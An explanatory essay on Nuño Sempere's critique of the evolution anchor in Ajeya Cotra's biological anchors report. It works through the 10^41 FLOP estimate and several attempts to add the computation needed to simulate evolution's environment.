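# Nuño Sempere's critique of the evolution anchor in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

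## What the evolution anchor is and how it was calculated

The evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to match the work natural selection did in producing human intelligence. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put it at about 10^41 arithmetic operations, a rough total of all the computation animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that this total covers neurons but omits the environment that stimulates them, which would also have to be simulated to rerun evolution on a computer. He did not know how large the omission was but thought it could be many orders of magnitude, so he found the estimate less convincing as a guide to how much computation AI might need.

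Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know how soon that work might matter. She circulated the report as a draft and asked readers not to share it too widely, but it still became influential. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common source people deferred to on when advanced AI will arrive.

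### From biology to a date

Cotra set out to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), she said this would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five or so. The definition doesn't specify how the software works internally, so for the calculation she narrowed it to a single trained model, similar to the language model GPT-3, whose copies would have that effect once people were running them everywhere.

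She then split the forecast into two questions. The first is how much computation it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and the second is in what year some project will be able to afford that much. The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one basic step of computer arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of such steps per second. Because the quantities differ so widely, they are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so six OOMs is a factor of a million.

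Cotra's report uses three trends, listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, to estimate roughly when training would become affordable. In the report, better algorithms halve the required computation every two or three years. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy. Combined with the estimate of how much computation training requires, these trends gave a median date of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

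According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer looks plausible, mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% assumed in the report. That error affects the estimate of how fast the gap between available and required compute closes, whereas the evolution anchor is used to estimate how large the gap was to begin with.

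### Six starting guesses

By 2020, nobody had trained transformative AI (TAI), so Cotra had no trend to extend. She turned to the one known example of general intelligence, the human brain, and asked how much computation had gone into making it. Each way of answering gives a biological anchor, a quantity from biology used as a starting guess for the computation needed to train TAI.

The answers vary greatly because it is unclear what counts as "training" a brain. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does as one person grows up. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP/s, and about a billion seconds pass between birth and age 32, which makes 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this figure was far too low, since machine learning needs much more experience than people do (GPT-3 was trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes of reading), so she raised the median by three orders of magnitude.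 She then excluded the amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since these had not produced anything transformative, which raised the median by one more order of magnitude.

Three other anchors are based on the size of the brain instead of its history. They assume that a transformative model runs on about ten times the computation of a human brain and needs as many training examples as existing neural networks would need at that size. The computation needed for training then depends on how long one example lasts. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length, meaning how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it may take a ten-minute game for one that plays StarCraft, and for an animal under natural selection it takes until the animal has reproduced or failed to. The three anchors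 use a short, a medium and a long horizon. The genome anchor also uses the long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Because it has far fewer parameters, the model needs far fewer examples.

| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
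| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, seconds to minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized model, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, minutes to days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, weeks to decades per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
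| None of them | More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Each weight in this table is Cotra's probability that the anchor gives the right range for the smallest amount of computation that would be enough. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough, and about 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's amount or less would be, so she gave the evolution anchor the difference, 10%. She told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part, though giving every anchor the same weight left the median date much the same.

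The last 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century. She thought someone could defend 25% here, but not 50%. Her main reason was that machine learning had already matched some of what animals do with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. Training AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program from 2019, took about 10^23 FLOP, which by her estimate is less than the computation done in one second of the history of nervous systems. If evolution were the right measure, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

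She also saw ways to use less computation than evolution did. The size of a wild population depends on how many animals its habitat can feed, so it isn't optimized to save computation. Survival in the wild is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can still die of bad luck, and an artificial environment could test for intelligence more directly. She doubted that even an expert could be confident that a training run on the scale of the evolution anchor would fail, because it is so far outside anyone's experience.

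### Multiplying out to 10^41

The evolution anchor is the most pessimistic of the six anchors. It assumes that today's algorithms would find an intelligent mind about as efficiently as natural selection would if someone simulated it from a very primitive start, such as a few dozen randomly connected neurons. The computation required would then equal the amount evolution used, which Cotra estimated by multiplying a length of time by a rate of computation.

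For the time, she took the point at which animals split from the other complex-celled organisms, about 600 million years ago, because virtually all animals have neurons of some kind. One could start earlier, as she remarked to Filan, but she did not. Six hundred million years is about 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. (She is loose about this. The same passage of the report also speaks of a billion years, and in the interview the figure is 1.2 billion. Since everything else in the estimate is uncertain by much more than a factor of two or four, it makes little difference.)

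Nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny worms, contribute at least as much to the rate as animals with big brains. Cotra assumed a population of 10^21, based on a blog post on wild-animal numbers that gives a range of 10^20 to 10^22. She also assumed 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, so this is roughly one operation per synapse per second. Her figure for the human brain is based on about the same rate per synapse. Together the worms perform 10^25 FLOP/s.

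Now compare people. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, a little less than the worms. A single human brain does the work of a hundred billion nematodes, but there are more than a hundred billion nematodes for every human. And this comparison flatters the humans, because it uses the population of today. For nearly all of the past 600 million years there were no people at all, while the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. So Cotra let the worms stand in for the whole animal kingdom through the whole period:

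10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

(Readers may meet other figures. Astral Codex Ten gives 10^45, which is four OOMs more than the report does.)

In 2020 a dollar bought at most about 10^17 FLOP, at a price Cotra considered optimistic. A training run of 10^41 FLOP would have cost about 10^24 dollars, roughly ten billion times the world's annual economic output. The anchor can matter to a forecast for this century only because Cotra assumes that prices will fall, budgets will grow and algorithms will improve for decades.

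Ahuja and Schmidt list four premises that must hold for the result of this multiplication to be informative about AI. Human-level intelligence must be roughly what is needed to transform the economy. Developing TAI must require no more computation than developing human intelligence did. FLOP must be a reasonable measure of what neurons do. Finally, the brain activity of every animal that ever had neurons must be a fair measure of "what it took" to produce human intelligence. Sempere rejects this last premise.

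### From one number to a range

Cotra's forecast used a range of values rather than the single figure 10^41. She first put a range around each input: the length of the period, the computation in a worm's nervous system, the size of the population, and how much better or worse human designs might be than brains. She then multiplied the result by a second, very wide distribution, to allow for how far the true requirement might lie from the anchor. This distribution has a median of about zero OOMs, so it leaves the middle estimate unchanged. Its standard deviation is about five OOMs, a factor of 100,000, and it has a longer tail towards smaller amounts.

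The lean reflects Cotra's view that evolution's budget would be enough and that much less might be too. The median of 10^41 is in slight tension with that view because it puts half of the probability above 10^41, so even someone who fully accepts the evolution anchor is not treating that figure as an upper limit.

For the lifetime anchor, by contrast, Cotra moved the median up by three orders of magnitude and gave the distribution a tail towards larger amounts, because she had reasons to think that the raw biological figure was too low. She also had reasons to think that the raw figure for evolution was too high, namely the oversized populations and the noisy test of fitness. She considered moving the evolution median down accordingly but decided against it.

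### What Cotra thought she might have missed

Part of her explanation is that she lacked time. She had thought about this hypothesis the least, wanted to keep the report simple, and expected that more research could easily improve the inputs. She was also concerned that lowering the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude could have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which is already at 10^38. That would be odd, since the reason to choose the evolution anchor is to be more pessimistic about our algorithms. She also expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that TAI would take far more computation than all animal brains ever performed. She disagreed with them, but thought that this anchor, of all the anchors, should leave room for their view.

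Cotra's remaining reason, which bears most directly on the later dispute, was that she might have undercounted. Evolution began before there were neurons, so perhaps the estimate should somehow include the evolution of earlier cells. For early animals with only a handful of neurons, simulating their DNA properly might also take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Either correction would raise the total and would have taken time to work out, so she left the distribution where it was and called this "an easy fudge" to make up for what she might have left out.

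"Fudge" seems a fair description. Cotra had reasons to think 10^41 was too high and reasons to think it was too low, but she measured neither and treated them as cancelling out. The spread of five orders of magnitude may make this harmless if the missing computation is modest. Otherwise the spread does not help much, and nothing in the report indicates how large the missing computation could be.

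The two omissions she names, DNA and cells that were not yet neurons, are also inside the organism. She does not list the seas and soils in which the organisms lived, or the other creatures they had to find or avoid. In another part of the report, on how to shorten the training of AI systems, she does mention the computation needed to run an environment, and there she expects it to be substantially less than the computation needed to run the agent that acts in it.

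## Sempere's argument: the estimate leaves out the environment

Sempere published his objection on 10 August 2022, two years after Cotra wrote her draft. He accepted most of her reasoning. He found her comparison of worms and humans plausible at first sight, though he hadn't looked at the literature behind it. He also agreed that anyone who literally reran evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as a human.

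That belief is why the estimate mattered to him, even though it carries only 10% of the weight in Cotra's forecast. He found the anchor particularly forceful as an outside view, meaning a forecast based on a comparable past case instead of the details of the case at hand. Someone who distrusts every theory about how machine learning will develop can still accept that natural selection produced human intelligence once, and that repeating the process would probably produce it again. But then the number has to be the cost of repeating the process, and Sempere thought it wasn't. His argument goes roughly like this:

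1. What a neuron does depends on the stimuli that reach it.
2. Those stimuli come from a world outside the animal, and the world changes in response to what the animal does.
3. So nobody can compute what the neurons do without also computing the world.
4. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP cover only the neurons.
5. Rerunning evolution would therefore cost more than 10^41 FLOP.

He doesn't spell out the second half of premise 2, but his example depends on it. The example is AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Training such a program means running the network that chooses the moves and also keeping track of the board, because every move changes the position that the network sees next. (A Go board has 361 points, so keeping track of it costs almost nothing. The example establishes that an environment costs something, which is a much weaker claim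 than that it costs a lot.)

Alexey Guzey, one of two people who reviewed the post, argued that looking only at which neurons fired, and ignoring everything the organisms observed, probably saves orders of magnitude of computation, but that nobody knows in advance how to make the neurons fire without working through the environment. Someone with a complete recording of every nerve impulse since the first neurons could play it back with about 10^41 FLOP, without simulating the environment. No such recording exists, and it would be useless for rerunning evolution because a rerun would produce different animals.

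### How expensive the environment would have to be

Sempere makes his case in words, but it is easy to write as a sum. Let T be the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds. Let N be the computation that all living neurons do per second, about 10^25 FLOP/s, and let E be the environment cost, the computation needed to simulate one second of the world around them. Then:

total = T × (N + E)

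Setting E to zero gives Cotra's estimate. For any other value, the total is 1 + E/N times as large, so the anchor rises by log10(1 + E/N) orders of magnitude. An environment that takes much less compute than the neurons barely changes the total, and one that takes much more accounts for almost all of it.

Misha Yagudin, the other reviewer, thought the environment might cost about as much as the neurons but could also cost far more. He told Sempere how worried he would be in four cases:

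| Environment cost E | E/N | Total FLOP | Rise in OOMs | Yagudin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP/s | 0.1 | 1.1 × 10^41 | 0.04 | Within the model's precision |
| 10^25 FLOP/s | 1 | 2 × 10^41 | 0.3 | Concerning |
| 10^26 FLOP/s | 10 | 1.1 × 10^42 | 1.04 | A mistake |
| 10^35 FLOP/s | 10^10 | 10^51 | 10 | A disaster |

The two middle verdicts seem too harsh. Cotra lost almost a factor of two by rounding the number of seconds, and even the "mistake" moves the anchor by only one OOM, a fifth of her five-OOM standard deviation. The last case is different because ten OOMs is two standard deviations.

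Sempere gives two examples of how much computing power a simulated environment might need. The first is Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a landscape of blocks. He added the peak speeds of the recommended processor and graphics card and got about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The second is a £1.2 billion weather computer that runs at 60 petaFLOPS, or 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. He mentions it because simulating a planet as large as Earth, with a complex atmosphere, might take far more computing power than current supercomputers have.

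Simulating the environment might take a lot of compute, but so does simulating the neurons, at about 10^25 FLOP/s. Matching that would take about 170 million of the weather computers or 20 trillion copies of Minecraft. Adding the weather computer to the formula raises the anchor by about three billionths of an order of magnitude, and adding Minecraft raises it by far less. Sempere says in a footnote that Minecraft's compute is tiny beside that of the neurons, but he doesn't mention that the same is true of the weather computer. So neither example supports his claim that the error could be many orders of magnitude. That claim depends on whether simulating a world good enough to produce intelligence would take around 10^25 FLOP/s or more.

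That is less far-fetched than it looks from the illustrations. The Minecraft figure is for one computer, not a world with 10^21 inhabitants. The weather computer simulates only the atmosphere, and Sempere notes that simulating everything below it would take additional computation. He didn't know how finely it divides the atmosphere, but weather models generally use cells kilometres wide, which are too coarse to simulate a worm.

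The threshold of 10^25 FLOP/s, divided among 10^21 animals, comes to 10^4 FLOP/s each, which is what Cotra allows for one worm's nervous system. The environment therefore starts to matter once simulating it takes more computation per worm than simulating the worm's neurons, and 10,000 operations a second is not much for simulating a body, the soil it moves through and the bacteria it eats. But a coarse simulation could let millions of worms share one patch of soil, which would reduce the computation per worm.

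Because the formula has only two terms, E also has to include the computation that bodies do without neurons. One reader of the post pointed out that simple organisms do a great deal of this computation, spread across many cells, and gave the immune system as an example. People who picture E as a physics simulation will tend to forget this computation.

### What kind of world would be enough

Sempere didn't try to settle how detailed the world would have to be. He left two research questions:

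- What is the least fine-grained world in which we would expect natural selection to produce intelligent life?
- How much computation would it take to simulate that world?

He thought the questions might suit Epoch AI or AI Impacts, another research organisation, though he wasn't sure the answers would change many estimates besides his own. He also conceded that his range, from Minecraft to a whole Earth simulated as precisely as we now simulate the atmosphere, was too broad.

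The first question is harder because ours is the only world known to have produced intelligent life. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours on it in 2023, made little headway, and came to doubt that it was the right question. A full answer would describe a smaller world with fewer animals. Estimating the computation for that world would mean guessing how much would have been enough for evolution, whereas the anchor's appeal was supposed to be that it measured how much evolution actually used.

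They distinguish the computation evolution actually took to produce human-level intelligence from the computation people would need to do something similar with modern AI and simulation technology. Critics of the anchor tend to conflate the two. The distinction is a problem for Sempere because the real environment performed no FLOP, so it is hard to say what Cotra left out of the historical total. The environment adds to the estimate only when someone has to simulate it. But this is also a problem for Cotra's readers if they want to know how much computation a rerun of evolution would take, because they then have to count the environment.

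Experiments with artificial evolution may eventually help with the first question. The researcher Walsman and his colleagues run simulations to find out what kinds of environments and agents certain behaviours need in order to emerge. According to the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, their results suggest that the size and complexity of the environment may matter as much as the size of the model. That fits Sempere's suspicion, although these behaviours are a very long way from human intelligence.

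### Cotra's reasons for leaving the environment out

A reader of the post pointed out that Cotra had considered environments. In her report's discussion of objections, she writes that all the biological anchors assume that running the model, rather than its environment, takes up the overwhelming majority of the computation used in training. Her formula for training a neural network has no term for the environment.

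How well she could defend this depended on the kind of training. For a model that works only with text, code, images, audio or video, the "environment" is a string of tokens or pixels, and processing it takes almost no computation. Some abstract mathematical environments might also need very little computation and still be rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents. She thought such environments would probably be enough to train a transformative model, though she wasn't confident.

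Cotra was less sure about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, when it requires a rich simulated world with complex physics or other creatures. She still expected the model to use more computation than the world. As she understood it, programs that play video games used roughly as much computation as the games themselves. These programs were far from perfect, so larger ones could still do better at the same games, and the computation used by the games would not have to grow faster than that used by the programs. If a world needed several intelligent agents, they could all be copies of one model.

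Sempere agreed that the passage discusses his concern but doubted that it settles the matter, and he pointed to Cotra's own hedges. He didn't blame her for this, since the report was already long enough.

Her reasoning is also difficult to apply to evolution because it works best when the agents are large and the world is simple, so that a bigger model can keep learning from the same game. In the evolution estimate, nearly all the computation happens in nervous systems the size of a nematode's. Minecraft needs about 50 million times as much computation as one of those worms, so 50 million worms would have to share a single Minecraft-sized world before they used as much computation as the world itself. Her assumption may well hold for the AI systems she had in mind but not for the worms.

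Another reader made a similar distinction between the anchors. This reader argued that the lifetime and neural-network anchors assume environments like the ones developers already use, so ignoring the computation needed to run them seems reasonable, but that this is much harder to justify for the evolution anchor. Someone replied that a longer training run needn't use an environment that takes more computation to run. The AI might play fairly simple games for an enormously long time, and the environment's share of the total computation would stay the same. The first reader granted that both possibilities were plausible.

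Cotra did tell Filan that a shortage of data or environments might delay TAI even after the computation became affordable. That is a reason to expect TAI later than her model predicts, but it isn't an estimate of the computation needed to simulate the environment.

### Whether the anchor describes a rerun at all

Yagudin questioned whether the anchor refers to simulating all of evolution. When Cotra writes that we should expect our algorithms "to be about as efficient as natural selection", she may only be guessing how much searching it takes to find an intelligent mind, using the history of brains as a measure. On that reading, nobody would need to simulate the environment, so leaving it out of the estimate is not an error.

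Cotra's wording allows both readings. She says that training requirements will "resemble" the computation done in animal brains, adjusted for how sophisticated current algorithms are, which sounds like a guess about efficiency. But she also describes the hypothesis as assuming that human designers have done very little to improve on "a baseline of simulating natural selection" from a primitive nerve net. That baseline is a rerun of evolution, which requires an environment.

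Sempere broadly agreed with Yagudin that the text is unclear. The efficiency reading does make the calculation work, but only by assuming that our algorithms search about as well as natural selection. Unlike the claim that repeating evolution would probably work, this assumption depends on an opinion about algorithms, and people who distrust such opinions have no special reason to accept it. Even on the efficiency reading, if the AI has to learn by acting in a simulated world, running that world still takes computation.

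### Improving on nature

Some readers thought the omission hardly mattered, because people could produce intelligence with less computation than evolution used. Cotra had mentioned two ways to do this, smaller populations and cleaner tests of intelligence. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a recent version of this idea in discussing whether AI that learns on digital tasks could go on to do most real-world work. It argues that evolution blindly shaped the way humans learn for hunting on the savanna, and that this way of learning turned out to work for abstract mathematics as well. AI companies can aim for methods that work widely, measure whether they do, and try again.

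Sempere did not dispute that people could do better than evolution, and he broadly agreed with Yagudin, who expected AI to need less computation than evolution did. He objected that Cotra had not started with the computation evolution used and then adjusted it for human ingenuity. She had estimated a different quantity, which left out the environment, so nobody can assume that ingenuity makes up for the omission.

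Another reason to keep N and E separate is that a smaller population reduces N but doesn't necessarily reduce E. Suppose simulating the world takes 10^24 FLOP/s, a tenth as much as simulating the neurons, and a designer needs only a thousandth of the animals. N falls from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP/s. If the world stays the same size, the total falls only from 1.1 × 10^41 to about 10^40 FLOP, a factor of eleven instead of a thousand, and the environment now accounts for 99% of the total. To get the full reduction, the designer would have to shrink the world along with the population, which again raises the question of how small a world would be enough.

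Small populations also have drawbacks. In the simulations that the Kempner Institute describes, a larger population was less likely to die out early from something pathological, which gave interesting behaviours more time to establish themselves. A cleaner test of intelligence looks like the safer way to save compute. If it means that evolution needs fewer generations, it shortens T, which reduces the compute needed to simulate both the neurons and the world.

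### Simple worlds and recorded ones

One reader of the post was entirely unconvinced that environments were a problem. The reader argued that if training data can replace a complex environment, developers need almost no extra computation to provide one, and that where it can't, they can simulate surroundings and other agents with much less computation than nature needed to produce them. Sempere didn't dispute either point, though he called the second a matter of degree. He also worried that a simulation of many interacting agents in a shared world would be hard to divide among processors, a difficulty that a FLOP count doesn't measure.

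An agent in a simulated world can try something and see what happens, but an agent that learns from recorded data sees only what followed from the recorded actions. To make up for this, the data would have to contain the world's response to everything the agent might try, like a giant lookup table. AlphaGo began by imitating recorded games of human experts but improved further by playing against itself, and the next version skipped the imitation altogether.

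Still, the board that AlphaGo played on takes about as little computation to simulate as an environment can. An environment has to respond to the agent, but it doesn't necessarily have to be detailed, and the reader who brought up AlphaGo's self-play thought it plausible that the AI would still account for most of the operations. The Go example doesn't show whether an environment that simple could produce general intelligence rather than just a superb Go player.

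Recorded human data also can't replace a simulated world if the aim is to repeat evolution. According to Forethought, developers have so far improved their training data mostly by extracting skill that already exists in human minds or in things people have built, such as software. This is a good reason to expect TAI to require less computation than evolution did, because developers don't have to recreate the world in which people acquired those skills. But it doesn't reduce the computation needed to rerun evolution. A simulated population that starts from a few dozen randomly connected neurons has no human writing to learn from, so all of its experience has to come from the simulated world.

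## How much computation the environment could add

The neurons in Cotra's estimate together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, so simulating the rest of the world would have to take roughly that much computation to change the evolution anchor. Several people's estimates of this added computation range from a negligible amount to a total of 10^60 FLOP, mostly because they chose very different levels of detail for the simulated world.

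### Running existing simulations for longer

The lowest figures come from Ahuja and Schmidt, who set out to extend Sempere's critique during a two-month mentorship programme at Epoch AI. They took his two examples and asked how many operations the computers would perform if they ran for the whole of evolutionary history, which they took to be 10^16 seconds. The hardware recommended for Minecraft would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP. For the atmosphere, they chose the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer smaller than the weather computer Sempere had mentioned. At its peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, it would perform 4 × 10^29 FLOP, or four trillionths of Cotra's total. They treated this figure as a minimum because the simulation covers only the air.

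These figures are too high in one respect, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, because a computer doesn't need a billion years to simulate a billion years. The Earth Simulator simulated a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. At that rate, simulating 10^16 seconds of weather would take only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as the figure for Minecraft. The figure for a whole planet's atmosphere is this low only because the model is so coarse. Neither program simulates anything a worm could live on, so neither figure helps much in estimating the computation needed to simulate a world in which animals evolve.

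### A graphics card for every ten metres

A reader of Sempere's post worked backwards from a budget. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would raise the anchor by only 0.15 OOMs, which is a rounding error in this context. The reader then asked what that budget would buy if someone spread it evenly over the Earth's surface:

4 × 10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 5 × 10^14 square metres ≈ 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre

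A ten-by-ten-metre square would get about 10^12 FLOP/s. That is roughly what one high-end graphics card can do, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and equals one or two of Sempere's Minecraft computers. The reader thought this was probably enough, and certainly enough for a very detailed physics simulation.

The reader also suggested ways to reduce the computation needed, such as simulating a smaller planet with more habitable land and concentrating computing power where the creatures are. If the compute budget were still too small, it could grow by three orders of magnitude without changing the forecast much, because Cotra's distribution is so wide.

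Sempere wasn't sure he accepted the division into squares. Animals, water and air cross from one square to the next, so the cards would have to keep exchanging information about their edges. He suggested a series of separate rooms instead, which would avoid the problem but make a rather different world. He liked the idea of moving computing power around, but worried about memory and about keeping the world consistent. Even after every animal has left a valley, the simulation has to keep it in the right condition for when one returns. A count of operations doesn't include any of these requirements.

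The squares also have no depth. The oceans are about 3,700 metres deep on average, so a square of open sea covers 370,000 cubic metres of water, and its graphics card can perform only two or three million operations a second for each cubic metre. Most marine life is near the surface, which reduces the problem, but the early history of animals took place in the sea, and an estimate for a flat world may be a poor guide to the computation needed to simulate it.

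More computation doesn't always make a simulation more realistic, as an aerospace specialist noted in response to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo's essay on what developers could do with a trillion times more computation. For some problems, such as how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, engineers lack good experimental data. This matters less if the simulated world has to be demanding but doesn't have to resemble ours.

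### Detail for each place or for each animal

The same reader also tried assigning graphics cards to animals instead of places, and got a very different answer. Giving each of Cotra's 10^21 worms a modest graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s to simulate its environment would take seven orders of magnitude more computation than simulating the worms' neurons, bringing the total for rerunning evolution to 10^48 FLOP.

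But ten billion human-sized creatures fit easily. Each could have a graphics card running at about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough to render nearly photorealistic scenes in real time. The reader thought this case was closer to the truth, because the worms probably don't matter much.

The amount of computation the environment adds depends almost entirely on whether it is simulated per area or per animal, because only the per-animal total grows with the population. Spread over the Earth's surface, the worms in Cotra's estimate come to about 200 million in each ten-metre square, and under the per-area approach one card would simulate the environment for all of them.

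Neighbouring worms could share the computation for conditions that are the same for all of them, but not for what each one does to its surroundings. Suppose the square is a field, and the simulation divides the top ten centimetres of soil into cubes a millimetre across. That makes ten billion cubes, and the card can do about 100 operations a second for each. This would be enough to simulate a chemical spreading through the soil, updating its concentration in each cube several times a second, so that worms could follow a scent. Temperature and moisture might fit as well if they changed slowly. But very little computation would be left for grains of soil that move when a worm pushes them, for the bacteria it eats, or for the worm's own body.

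One response is to dismiss the worms, but this fits poorly with the rest of Cotra's calculation, which uses worms to stand in for all animals. The first animals with neurons were also small. Early in a rerun, natural selection would have nothing larger to work on, so the world would have to be detailed enough for tiny animals to succeed or fail in it. Later, a designer might reasonably replace the worms with something cruder. Another reader doubted crude replacements in general, and thought that comparisons with video games may drastically understate the complexity of many kinds of organism evolving together.

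### Why nobody found the right level of detail

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on these guesses but gave up after about twenty hours. They spent about five of those hours looking for a way to scale up an existing simulation to the history of the Earth. Today's simulations contain far fewer interacting things than the Earth. If every new organism can interact with all the others, doubling the number of organisms can more than double the computation needed, and Ahuja and Schmidt couldn't tell how steeply it would rise.

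The other fifteen hours went to Sempere's first research question, about how little detail a world could have and still produce intelligence. One idea was to include only the detail that human senses can perceive. This would set a definite limit, but it would leave out microorganisms, which have shaped human evolution even though people can't see them.

Shrinking the world raised similar problems. Human evolution surely didn't need the whole planet, but conditions inside an isolated dome depend on the climate outside it. A smaller planet avoids this problem but has fewer habitats and organisms, and so fewer mutations for selection to act on. They considered making up for the lost habitats by changing the remaining ones more often, but had no way to decide how often or how drastically. A rerun could also skip long periods in which nothing relevant to intelligence happened, but no one knows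 which periods those were. Every such decision would have taken the anchor further from what evolution actually did.

They also reviewed an earlier critique by Jennifer Lin, who argued that a rerun needs a complex environment and some way of connecting brains to it, which means simulating at least the relevant parts of bodies, such as sense organs and limbs. Lin didn't expect this to hold up progress, given how good virtual reality already was, but thought it could take a significant fraction of the total computation, though she gave no figure. The reader's budget of 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would be 29% of the total, so one can agree with Lin and still leave the anchor almost unchanged.

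### Counting energy instead

With the direct route blocked, Ahuja and Schmidt turned to an approach by Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, that avoids the question of detail. Erdil treats the whole Earth as a computer and asks how much computation its energy supply could have paid for. The link between energy and computation is Landauer's principle, a result in physics according to which erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

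E = k × T × ln 2

Here E is the energy in joules, T is the temperature in kelvins, and k is the Boltzmann constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. As they report it, Erdil's calculation goes like this:

1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, roughly the sunlight it absorbs.
2. At 3 kelvins, about the temperature of empty space, that energy could pay for 10^47 bit erasures a year.
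3. One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three OOMs.
4. Real physical systems are far less efficient than the theoretical limit, which removes four or five more.
5. Most of the energy did nothing for evolution, which removes another two or three.
6. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, a hundred times warmer than step 2 assumes, which removes the last two.

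This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The deductions add up to anything from ten to thirteen OOMs, so the same reasoning allows a total between 10^43 and 10^46. Only the first step rests on a measurement. The share of energy that "did something for evolution" is especially hard to determine, because it is unclear whether it includes the decay of dead matter or the loss of a gene from a population. Ahuja and Schmidt couldn't say where information processing stops.

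They tried to narrow the range by replacing Landauer's limit with the energy efficiency of a human. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy a person uses per brain FLOP. One version counts only the energy the brain consumes, and the other counts all the food a person eats. They treated the results, about 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10^40 for the whole body, as upper bounds because people presumably get more computation out of a joule than the environment does on average. Both are a little below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses were much lower, around 10^37 to 10^38 FLOP.

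It is unclear how Ahuja and Schmidt got their published figures. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of sunlight provides 4 × 10^33 joules. Multiplying the two gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude above the published bound, and the version based on food gives about 4 × 10^46. The published figures must therefore include other large deductions, which anyone using the figures as upper bounds would also need to defend. Ahuja and Schmidt released the work as an unpolished draft and warned that they might not have checked everything.

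There is also plenty of energy for Cotra's original estimate, so energy alone gives no reason to lower the anchor. At the efficiency of a human brain, all the neurons in her estimate would need about 2 × 10^11 watts, which is two millionths of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

A more serious problem is that an energy budget limits how much computation nature could have done, whereas Sempere wanted to know how much a computer would need to imitate nature. A glass of water contains about 10^25 molecules, which collide without anything having to compute their motion. A computer that performed one operation a second for each molecule would need 10^25 FLOP/s, as much as Cotra allows for every nervous system on Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt recognised this problem. Their summary lists Erdil's figure as a simulation of the whole Earth, but they explain later that it probably covers the activity of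 neurons plus a generous surplus, and leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. The figure could be a safer upper bound on the quantity Cotra was estimating, but it doesn't measure how much she left out.

### Simulating every atom

The highest estimate comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. The blogger argues that neurons deserve special treatment in the lifetime anchor because each operation in a growing brain helps make that brain more intelligent. Evolution instead improves DNA. A worm's neurons affect its DNA's future only by helping the worm survive and reproduce, as its gut does. So neurons have no "privileged position" in evolution, and a true upper bound has to cover whole organisms and their surroundings at the level of molecules, where DNA operates.

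The arithmetic is short. Each atom costs one operation a second. A person has 10^28 atoms, there are 10^10 people, and a further factor of 10^6 covers other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds this gives:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP

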